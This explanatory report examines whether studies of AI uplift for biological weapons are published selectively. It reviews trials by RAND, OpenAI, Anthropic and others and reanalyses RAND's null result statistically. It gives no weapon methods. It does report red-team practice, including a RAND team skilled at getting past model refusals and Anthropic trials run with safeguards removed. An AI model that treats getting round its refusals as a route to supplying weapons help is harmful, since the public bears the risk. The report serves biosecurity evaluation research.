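# Selective publication of studies on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

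## Uplift studies, information hazards and the suspected skew

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about biology. Since 2023 researchers have been testing whether that ability would help somebody who wanted to make a biological weapon. Usually, one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and the internet, and another group attempts the same task with only the internet. Researchers call the gain in performance from having the model *uplift*, and an experiment that compares the two groups an *uplift study*. AI companies cite such tests to support their claims about a new model's risks, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting them.

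Suppose two teams run the same experiment. One finds no difference between its groups and publishes. The other finds that the model helped a great deal and shows its draft to biosecurity experts, who advise against publishing because malicious readers might learn from it what has become possible. Both teams have behaved responsibly, but anyone who then searches the literature will find only the reassuring study. If this happens often, the published studies will suggest less danger than all the studies together would. Statisticians call this a *selection effect*, meaning that whether we see a result depends partly on what the result is.

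### What an uplift study measures

Studies include an internet-only group because much sensitive biology is already in print. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found adds nothing, however alarming its answers look. Some definitions require more than a gain over search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "material uplift" for an adversary's gain over public tools in scenarios with at least 100 casualties. Because researchers don't recruit would-be attackers, the published studies measure how students, laypeople and sometimes experts perform on tasks that stand in for an attacker's.

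Studying AI help with real weapons work, or publishing the results, may break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. This restriction reduces the amount of evidence but doesn't necessarily bias it, because it applies before anyone knows how a study will turn out.

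In some studies, participants write a plan for an attack or look for the facts that such a plan would need, and experts score what they produce. The RAND Corporation's 2024 study asked for plans and found no significant difference. OpenAI's study asked people working alone to find information for a set scenario of misuse. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both teams might have overstated their results, because neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon.

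Other studies test people with sets of questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI models to over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores, novices with AI models beat experts who had only the internet. Most of this work is easy to score with an answer key, but a right answer doesn't show that the person could carry out the procedure.

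*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Without a teacher, the participants attempted five tasks, beginning with accurate pipetting, that together stood in for a more dangerous project. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group. Trials like this are rare and expensive, and most earlier ones were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with complete beginners that was too small to yield statistically significant results.

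Zhang's and Hong's teams gave their participants much the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Zhang's team found a large gain, while Hong's found none distinguishable from chance. The difference in task probably accounts for much of the gap. Hong and colleagues point to manual skills that text conveys badly, and to novices who could not get good answers out of the models or recognise bad ones. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), warns against comparing uplift estimates across such different designs. If question sets tend to produce alarming results and laboratory trials reassuring ones, a change in the mix of studies could be mistaken for a change in what researchers are willing to publish.

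Hong and colleagues' main finding is a *null result*, meaning that they found no statistically significant difference between their groups, which does not rule out a real one. So few people finished the core sequence that the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about a quarter of the internet-only success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The team concluded that the models brought a modest benefit. Hurried readers will still count the trial among the *reassuring* results, which find little or no uplift, as opposed to the *alarming* ones, which find a substantial amount.

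### Why an alarming result is hard to publish

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied the vocabulary for the reluctance to publish. It defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable engineer who learns that a fission reaction can power a bomb may work out the rest, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough help. An attention hazard can come from facts already in print, because an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm and a prominent warning shortens that search.

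Bostrom catalogued these harms but declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore identifies a risk of publishing it, and anyone deciding whether to publish still has to weigh that risk against the benefits.

Biosecurity researchers took up the idea as their field shifted from guarding materials towards guarding knowledge. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) borrowed Bostrom's definition and discussed how the hazard depends on who learns the information. The same fact can be dangerous if a hostile state learns it but useless to a lone terrorist. Publishing an easy finding gives little to a few sophisticated adversaries, who will probably rediscover it anyway, but it may help a large number of unskilled ones who might never have found it. The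 researchers argued that, to count as highly hazardous, information should add significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available, which is very nearly the definition of uplift.

Their advice on uncertainty is the strongest general argument for withholding a study. They write that caution is usually the right response when nobody knows how hazardous a finding is, because underestimating the hazard does more harm than overestimating it. But they add that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. Both points apply to an alarming uplift study.

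A cautious researcher would fear that publishing an uplift study could help attackers in three ways. It might give readers a method, if it reproduced the model's advice or the participants' best answers. It might show them which model is worth using, and for what. Or it might alert people who had assumed an attack was beyond them that it has become feasible. There is some precedent for the last of these. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme of its own. In its March 2025 brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, also warned that reporting on safety tests "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand".

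Some of these concerns can be handled by editing. An editor can easily cut the method from a paper, and a team can leave the model unnamed, though outsiders will then struggle to check the work. The concern about feasibility is harder to address because it arises from the *headline result*, the direction and rough size of the finding without the methods or materials behind it, and only withholding that result would remove it.

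A null result raises hardly any of these difficulties because it contains no successful method to copy and no tool to recommend. If anything, it discourages people from trying. A reviewer who applies the same rule to both kinds of paper will pass the reassuring one and hesitate over the alarming one, so the published literature can skew toward reassurance even if nobody intends it.

Review by committee may increase the difference. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, described one such review of a sensitive security study that his company and Microsoft had written up. He said that reviewers' opinions followed their own tolerance for risk, and that the least tolerant could have outsized influence because material is removed from a paper until every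 reviewer is satisfied.

Some researchers publish despite their concerns, however. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their result was a potential attention hazard but still published it, naming the models and leaving out the operational detail. They argued that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it. Reassuring results can be scrutinised too. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of releasing Hong and colleagues' trial before authorising publication. An outsider cannot tell whether the board would have been as willing if the models had helped a great deal.

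### What caution costs

The most instructive of Lewis and colleagues' cases concerns a bacterial toxin. In 2013 researchers identified what they took to be a new type that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. At their request, the journal let them publish without depositing the genetic sequence in a public database. This shut out most of the laboratories that might have worked on a treatment, though it had looked prudent. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins.

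A withheld uplift result could be wrong in the same way. Officials who heard of it in private would have few critics to point out the error, and they could end up too worried while the public was too calm. The toxin case is a reason not to assume that withheld studies are more accurate than published ones.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers concerned about catastrophic risks, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish add more everyday harms of secrecy. Defenders cannot prepare for a threat nobody has described to them, overseers cannot stop dangerous work they have not heard of, and able newcomers go elsewhere because the field looks empty. Bostrom had already observed that secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

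Their sharpest complaint is that whoever invokes an information hazard can end a discussion and then decline to give reasons, on the ground that the reasons may be hazardous too. Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the 2018 paper, disagreed in the comments beneath the post. He wrote that the main motive for discretion in biosecurity is often, perhaps usually, political delicacy rather than information hazards, because a clumsy contribution can alienate the people whose support a good policy needs. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar point about AI companies, arguing that information hazards may partly explain why their test reports are opaque, but probably not entirely. If so, some of the gaps in the record that outsiders attribute to danger have more ordinary causes.

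### Publication bias, the usual way round and in reverse

*Publication bias*, which most scientists already know about, is the selection effect that arises when a study's result influences whether anyone publishes it. It normally works in the opposite direction from the skew suspected here. In most fields where it occurs, null results are the ones that go unpublished. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which fewer than 2 in 100 articles on prognostic markers (signs of how a disease will develop) or on animal models of stroke reported null findings, a share that would be unlikely if every experiment were reported honestly.

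The bias has ordinary causes. Reviewers treat null results more harshly, other scientists cite them less, and researchers move on to more promising work to advance their careers. When some psychology journals began accepting studies before the results were known, the share of null findings rose substantially. Because of the bias, published effects in the affected fields tend to look larger than they are. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that the bias varies considerably between disciplines and cite critics who think its extent has been overstated.

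Research on AI and biological weapons may well be an exception to the usual bias toward publishing positive results. A null result answers a question that companies and legislators are asking, and security reviewers have little reason to object to it. A positive finding is more likely to raise objections. If this caution outweighs ordinary publication bias, the public record understates uplift instead of exaggerating it. But researchers may still leave a small null trial unpublished because they find it dull, and an alarming number can still attract attention. These pressures work in opposite directions, and reasoning about incentives cannot establish which is stronger.

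The suspicion of a skew therefore contains three separate questions, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

Determining whether researchers and companies withhold alarming results more often than reassuring ones takes more than a plausible motive. It requires documented decisions about what to release, or at least studies known to have been finished and not released.

Withholding studies does not necessarily change what the public record suggests. Suppose ten teams finish comparable studies, six with alarming results and four with reassuring ones, and all four reassuring studies appear. If only two of the alarming studies appear, readers see twice as many reassuring results as alarming ones, even though most of the ten studies were alarming. If five of the alarming studies appear, readers miss very little, because the published studies still lean the same way as the full set.

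To correct for the suspected skew, a reader needs some estimate of how often each kind of result goes unpublished, and withheld studies are hard to count. Without that estimate, assuming that the missing studies are all alarming is as much a guess as assuming that none are missing.

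## Listing the published studies and which way they point

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists ten earlier studies with human participants in an appendix. The list is a good starting point, but its entries need checking against the original studies. It attributes Zhang and colleagues' study to "Arora", so anyone who merged it with another list could count the same study twice. The paper's main text describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's early evaluations as lacking control groups, but the appendix records controlled trials by both companies. In one of the ten studies, three experts scored a model's answers to 120 prompts, which tests the model but not people using it.

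Many of the other results come from *system cards*, the documents in which AI companies report a model's tests and safeguards at release. Anthropic published one in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, and another in June for its successor, Claude Mythos 5. The latest entries are a July 2026 trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, reported in *Threshold Exceedance*, and a November trial reported in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

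That makes at least eighteen public studies with human participants. The direction in the last column is a judgement, and "unclear" means the evidence points both ways. Five studies had no group working without AI, so they cannot measure uplift. Their direction is based on what the researchers concluded. The *p*-value in RAND's row is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05.

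| Date | Run by | Models | People and task | Comparison group | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MIT class | Public chatbots | About three groups of non-scientists; asking how someone might cause a pandemic | None | Relevant information; no estimate of uplift | Alarming |
| January 2024 | RAND | Models from summer 2023 | 15 teams; attack plans | Internet only | No significant difference (*p* = 0.64) | Reassuring |
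| January 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students; finding information | Internet only | Accuracy up 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10; not significant after correction | Reassuring |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 | 30 experts; mixed weapons tasks | Control group | No significant difference | Reassuring |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude | 8 people; laboratory work | Control group | No evidence of uplift | Reassuring |
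| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Small groups of novices; weapon-acquisition plans | Internet only | Higher scores, but critical mistakes in even the best plan | Unclear |
| March 2025 | Kevin Esvelt, MIT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Graduate biologists; predicting the effects of an unfamiliar threat | Internet only | Slightly lower scores; not significant | Reassuring |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 people per group; weapon-acquisition plans | Internet only | 2.53 and 1.70 times the internet-only score | Alarming |
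| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 v 11 PhD-level biologists; virology protocol | Internet only | 1.97 times the internet-only score | Alarming |
| December 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | 5 v 5 novices; laboratory work | Internet only | 3 of 5 v 1 of 5 finished at the first attempt; not significant | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Mid-2025 models | 153 novices; laboratory work | Internet only | 4 of 77 v 5 of 76 finished; not significant | Reassuring |
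| February 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 models | 57 novices; eight sets of biology problems | Internet only | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times higher (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Alarming |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 v 6 PhD-level biologists; virology protocol | Internet only | Mean score 0.64 v 0.37; significant | Alarming |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 PhD-level biologists; catastrophic scenarios | None | No plan both much improved by the model and likely to work | Reassuring |
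| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Five teams of three; catastrophic scenarios | None | Teams reported moderate to high uplift; every plan had critical gaps | Unclear |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert; defending a crop | None without AI | Two of three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs | Alarming |
| July 2026 | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Unreleased Amazon model | 139 people with a little college biology; attack plans | Internet only | No "material uplift" in biology | Reassuring |
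| November 2026 | Reflection AI | Beam | 10 v 10 novices; virology plan | Another AI model | Mean score 0.4 v 6.6; both medians zero | Reassuring |

### The first trials, and a laboratory pilot

The earliest study listed is also among the weakest evidence. In 2023 Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent about an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied relevant information, but no comparison group used a search engine, so the exercise cannot show whether the chatbots added anything. Two years later Esvelt published a small controlled trial in which biologists did no better with a model than without one, so at least one researcher has published in both directions.

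Unlike the classroom exercise, OpenAI's January 2024 trial compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology, and gave about half of each group GPT-4. Some participants used a research version that was more likely to answer dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively.

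None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. A study that tests many outcomes will probably find a "significant" one by luck. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each outcome, but it also lowers *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With about 25 people in each subgroup, OpenAI's study already had little power. Its result belongs among the reassuring ones, but all four averages rose, and the experts gained more than the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some training in biology might gain more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

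The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested hands-on laboratory work. Ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of such work tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group finished on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only group.

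With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. The groups would have had to differ by four people out of five for the result to be statistically significant. The design also narrowed the gap, because a specialist offered help to anyone who got stuck and because, the researchers concluded, the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

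The figures for the second attempt do not add up. The paper reports that one more person in the internet-only group succeeded, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three of five. The AI group's total of four is consistent. The correct gap after two attempts is therefore either one person or two, and anyone who copies the final percentages into a results table will copy the discrepancy too.

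### The novice study and its 4.16

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 is now the best-known number from the studies suggesting that AI helps. It is a ratio of odds, but it is easy to misread as a fourfold rise in accuracy, partly because they describe the assisted novices in their abstract as "4.16× more accurate". For somebody who would get 5% of the questions right unaided, the 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an assisted accuracy of between about 12% and 27%. Even the low end of that range is a large gain, and the result is hard to explain by chance.

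The results on six of the study's eight problem sets come from the same ten of its 57 participants. These ten, who had no science background, answered the written and multiple-choice sets over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding or design task each. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, the ten had a mean score of 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without it. On a set of practical virology questions, their mean score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it.

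The gain disappeared on one set, a long virology design exercise in which the group without AI scored 0.582 and the group with it scored 0.534. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given both groups the main published paper on the method, and they suspect this removed most of what a model could have contributed, since nobody had to find the key source. If they are right, some of the uplift in other studies comes from finding the right document quickly, and a trial that gives everyone the document will look more reassuring for that reason alone.

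### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic ran six of the thirteen trials that had a group working without AI. Its first two, a 2024 test of Claude 3 with 30 experts and a laboratory trial with eight people, found no evidence of a difference between the groups, but some of its later trials did.

In the trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, reports that the control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic then released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model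 would help people with basic technical training.

Epoch AI found the numbers hard to interpret. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the Opus 4 group must have scored about 63%. But Anthropic had defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold gain, which seems to require a score of 125%. The company had not published the grading rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders could not tell how serious a plan scoring 63% would be.

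Anthropic later tested biologists with doctorates. In the Mythos Preview trial, they had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for producing a particular virus. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial that allowed four days. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

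Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group but gives no scores for either. The means of 0.64 and 0.37 are readings from a chart, which also shows the older control group of eleven people from the Opus 4.5 trial. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives the lowest control score as 0.27. Mythos Preview raised scores by a factor of about 1.7 if the right comparison is 0.37, or about 2.4 if it is 0.27. The Mythos Preview group did better in both comparisons, but six people are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

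The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, read the control group's average as roughly ten critical failures and estimated that an average of four would mean about a 2% chance that a protocol had none. That estimate treats the failures as independent. If they were, four or five of the twelve people using Mythos Preview should have had fewer than four, but at most two did. People probably fail at the same few hard steps, in which case 2% is too high. The trial's results are therefore alarming about progress but reassuring about the finished protocols, and a one-word entry in a table would omit one of these findings.

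Anthropic's other recent exercises had no internet-only group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise catastrophic scenarios, and graders found none that was both substantially improved by the model and likely to succeed. Five teams of three attempted something similar with Mythos 5 and reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, although critical gaps remained in every plan.

The crop exercise in the same card was defensive. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were not, and each worked with somebody skilled at using AI models. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outscored every specialist pair. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic treated this as its strongest evidence that the model could stand in for scarce expertise. All six pairs had the model, however, so the exercise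 does not show how far the specialists would have led without it. (The card also reports significant uplift among seven chemists compared with three who had only the internet, but that trial concerned chemical weapons.)

Anthropic now has less reason to test novices. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a still later model, notes that the company already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and so concentrates on whether models can replace experts or speed up their work. Novice trials could therefore disappear from its system cards without anyone deciding to conceal a result. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants.

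### Tests of models without people

A second group of studies tests what models can do by themselves. Most of the results are alarming, and researchers publish them freely. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) reported that every AI agent tested (a model that can use software tools over many steps) beat the median human expert on all three of its computer-based biology tasks. Reflection AI compared thirteen models on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%, against a reference score of 31% for experts, and Reflection's own model, Beam, came first.

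RAND published one of the best-known null results in January 2024, but on 31 December 2025 it published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They argue that safety assessments place too much weight on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, and that this creates a false sense of security.

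Brent and McKelvey's paper, Anthropic's trials, and the study by Zhang and colleagues disprove the strongest version of the suspicion, that alarming findings never appear in public. But Brent and McKelvey did not measure uplift. Nobody followed the models' instructions, and no comparison group used a search engine to look for the same guidance.

Model scores are also a poor guide to how well people do with a model's help. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 0.492 by itself, while novices who could consult several models scored 0.253. On the pathogen questions, the assisted novices scored about the same as the average model, so how much users benefit from a model's ability evidently varies by task.

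The apparent skew therefore depends on which studies are counted. Including tests of models alone brings in many warnings, and the literature looks more reassuring if it is limited to human trials with an internet-only group.

### What the count shows

Thirteen human trials included a group working without AI. Seven are reassuring, four are alarming and two are unclear. All three from 2024 are reassuring. Of the ten published since, four are reassuring, four are alarming and two are unclear.

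The results depend on the task as much as on the date. None of the three laboratory trials is alarming, but four of the ten trials in which people wrote plans or answered questions are. Excluding the laboratory trials and those published in 2024 leaves seven, of which four are alarming, two are reassuring and one is unclear. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the trials were grouped after their results were known. Still, it does not look as if alarming results have been removed from the literature on a large scale.

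Factors other than selective publication could explain where the null results cluster. The 2024 trials tested models that knew less biology than later ones. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the two trials of February 2026, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Laboratory trials can also be so hard that nearly everyone fails. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that high failure rates in both groups reduced the statistical power of the Active Site trial.

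Reflection AI's trial had the same problem with a written task. Its participants had no science education and five hours to write a plan, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The company concluded that neither Beam nor the rival model, Kimi K3, offers novices material uplift. That is fair for most of the participants, since a model cannot have helped somebody score higher if they still scored zero. But one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. That person's result matters more than the median because a single capable attacker is enough to cause harm. The trial had no internet-only group, so nobody can say how much of the 56 was due to the model.

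Small samples produce null results even when an effect is real. If a model doubled the success rate on some task from 20% to 40%, a trial with ten people in each group would detect the difference only about 6% of the time using the usual exact test. Ten such trials would most likely yield nine or ten null results, and a reader who counted them would conclude that the model was harmless. When a small trial does report a large gain, the gain is probably exaggerated, because only a large difference reaches statistical significance in a small group. Anthropic's ratios from groups of eight to twelve people may be exaggerated for this reason.

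Counting also assumes that the studies use the same standard. The Amazon trial found no material uplift in biology, but it counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The gain also had to appear both among people who wrote a plan from scratch with the model and among people who used it to improve a plan they had already written. A model that helped greatly with only one of these tasks would not have met this standard. A study can therefore detect a real difference and still report "no material uplift", which is not the same as a null result.

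The size requirement alone changes how the other results compare. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points out of ten, or about 9% of the scale, and would have narrowly missed it. Zhang and colleagues' novices gained about 12 percentage points and would have narrowly met it. The Opus 4 group gained about 38 points. Ranking the studies by their published multiples would put the last two in the wrong order, because the novices' 4.16 is a ratio of odds from a low starting point, while the Opus 4 group's 2.53 is a ratio of scores.

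The choice of baseline can change the direction of a result as well as its size. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. Reflection AI asks whether Beam adds to the risk from comparable models that anyone can already download. The same model could look alarming against Anthropic's baseline and reassuring against Reflection AI's. If every company used Reflection AI's baseline, they could judge each new release no worse than the last while the total help available kept growing.

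Anthropic ran three of the four alarming trials. Of the seven trials it did not run, five are reassuring, one is alarming and one is unclear. That is much closer than the full set to the pattern that selective publication would produce, but it is also the pattern to expect if other companies seldom run such trials. The table cannot be used to tell whether a missing trial never took place or was never published. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic, out of seven leading companies, with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had published one eighteen months earlier and Meta had said that it ran one but had given no results.

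## Reading the two best-known null results

A null result is good evidence against uplift only if the study would probably have detected uplift had there been any. Readers learn little about AI from a study that would probably have come out null either way, and finding every withheld study would not make it more informative.

RAND's trial of January 2024 and Active Site's of February 2026 both found no significant difference between people with AI models and people without, but they leave quite different possibilities open. The upper end of a trial's confidence interval gives the largest benefit still reasonably compatible with the data.

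### RAND's twelve teams

RAND published its trial as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with its own attackers, aims and resources, and gave each scenario to three teams of three people. One team had only the internet. The other two also had a large language model each, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. Both models dated from summer 2023. RAND withheld their names so that readers would not judge a product by a few examples.

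Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. The teams did no laboratory work. RAND wanted every team to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, those who had given the lowest and highest scores explained why, and everyone then gave a final score. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This lowers the score of plans that do well on one measure and very badly on the other, so scores of 5 and 1 combine to 2.2 instead of the 3 that a simple average would give.

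The four internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points lower. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which begins at 7. The standard error of the difference measures how much it would vary by chance if RAND repeated the experiment. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a *t*-value of −0.49, and the *p*-value was 0.64.

### What twelve scores can rule out

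Mouton and colleagues published all twelve scores but no confidence interval. The intervals and power figures given here for RAND's trial were calculated for this report from those scores. A *t*-test that allows the two groups to have different variances reproduces RAND's *t*-value and gives a standard error of about 0.46 points and a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8.

The data are therefore compatible with models that made the average plan a whole point worse or raised it from 3.5 to 4.3, but not with models that lifted the average team into the satisfactory range, which would have taken a gain of about 3.5 points. That is reassuring about the models of 2023. But RAND's trial can't quite exclude a gain of 0.8, which is a tenth of the distance from 1 to 9, the threshold for a material gain in Amazon's trial of July 2026.

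Even this interval may be too narrow, because the scenarios differed in difficulty. Comparing the teams within each scenario and then averaging the four differences gives a range from about −1.4 to +1.0.

It also helps to ask what the trial could have found before anyone knew the scores. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that matters to them. With twelve teams whose scores varied this much, the true gain would have had to be about 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet-only average, to give RAND that chance. If the models had really added half a point, RAND would have obtained a significant result only about one time in six. (The upper end of the interval is lower than 1.4 because the teams with models happened to score slightly worse than the others.)

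Mouton and colleagues give a more generous account of the RAND study's sensitivity, writing that their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0. That is about the smallest *observed* difference that would have been significant. If the true gain were 1.0, the observed difference would fall below that threshold about half the time. They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. By the same arithmetic, with ten times as many teams, an observed difference would have to be about 0.3 to be significant. Making an observed difference of 0.22 significant would take about 17 times as many teams, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.22 would take more than 30 times as many.

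Separating the two models increases the uncertainty. The four teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, with an interval from about −1.8 to +2.0. They scored 0.88 higher on operational feasibility (*p* = 0.14) but 0.50 lower on biological feasibility (*p* = 0.68). RAND thought the operational gain might be random variation, which is reasonable given how many comparisons it made. Still, comparing four teams with four provides very little evidence about whether the better of the two models helped.

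With a comparison group this small, a single team can also change the average substantially. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it scored lowest. Without that team, the internet-only average would have been 3.70 instead of 3.52, a change nearly as large as the difference RAND reported between the groups.

### Refusals, and the team that scored highest

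The teams had limited access to the information in the models. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its users told RAND that they had gone back to searching the internet. LLM B answered more readily, but it gave useful answers in small pieces that users had to check. One team was pleased with LLM B and said it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the twelve.

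RAND's result therefore applies to models with working safeguards and users who had received a short introduction to the models. Mouton and colleagues did not test a model without safeguards, or one retrained for the purpose. If refusals hindered LLM A's teams, the null result partly measures how well the model's safeguards worked in 2023, and it would not apply to a model whose safeguards an attacker could remove.

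When RAND saw the teams struggling, it added a team of people who were skilled at getting past models' refusals but had no biological or operational experience. They used LLM B on one of the four scenarios and scored 5.24, the highest score of any team in the study. The two ordinary teams with models on that scenario had averaged 2.81. On its face, this suggests uplift that did not show up in the main comparison.

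After reading the chat logs and consulting the team, RAND's researchers instead concluded that its members had scored well because they read the scientific literature diligently and interpreted it correctly. In their view, neither the model nor the team's skill at getting around refusals had supplied the central ideas. The scoring also favoured the team. Because it started and finished late, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off would leave the team at 4.74, behind an ordinary team that scored 5.11 with LLM A.

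This explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell from chat logs how the same people would have done without a model, and no similar team worked with the internet alone. RAND also gave a model to two extra teams whose members knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Adding all three extra teams to the comparison would lower the average for teams with models from 3.30 to 3.18, so leaving them out did not produce the null result.

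### RAND's caveats and Walsh's critique

Mouton and colleagues listed three explanations for their null result other than the limits of the models. The participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design might have kept anyone from developing a viable plan, or planning such an attack might be so hard that every plan was bound to be deficient. They acknowledged that the first two could produce a null result even if the models could pose a threat.

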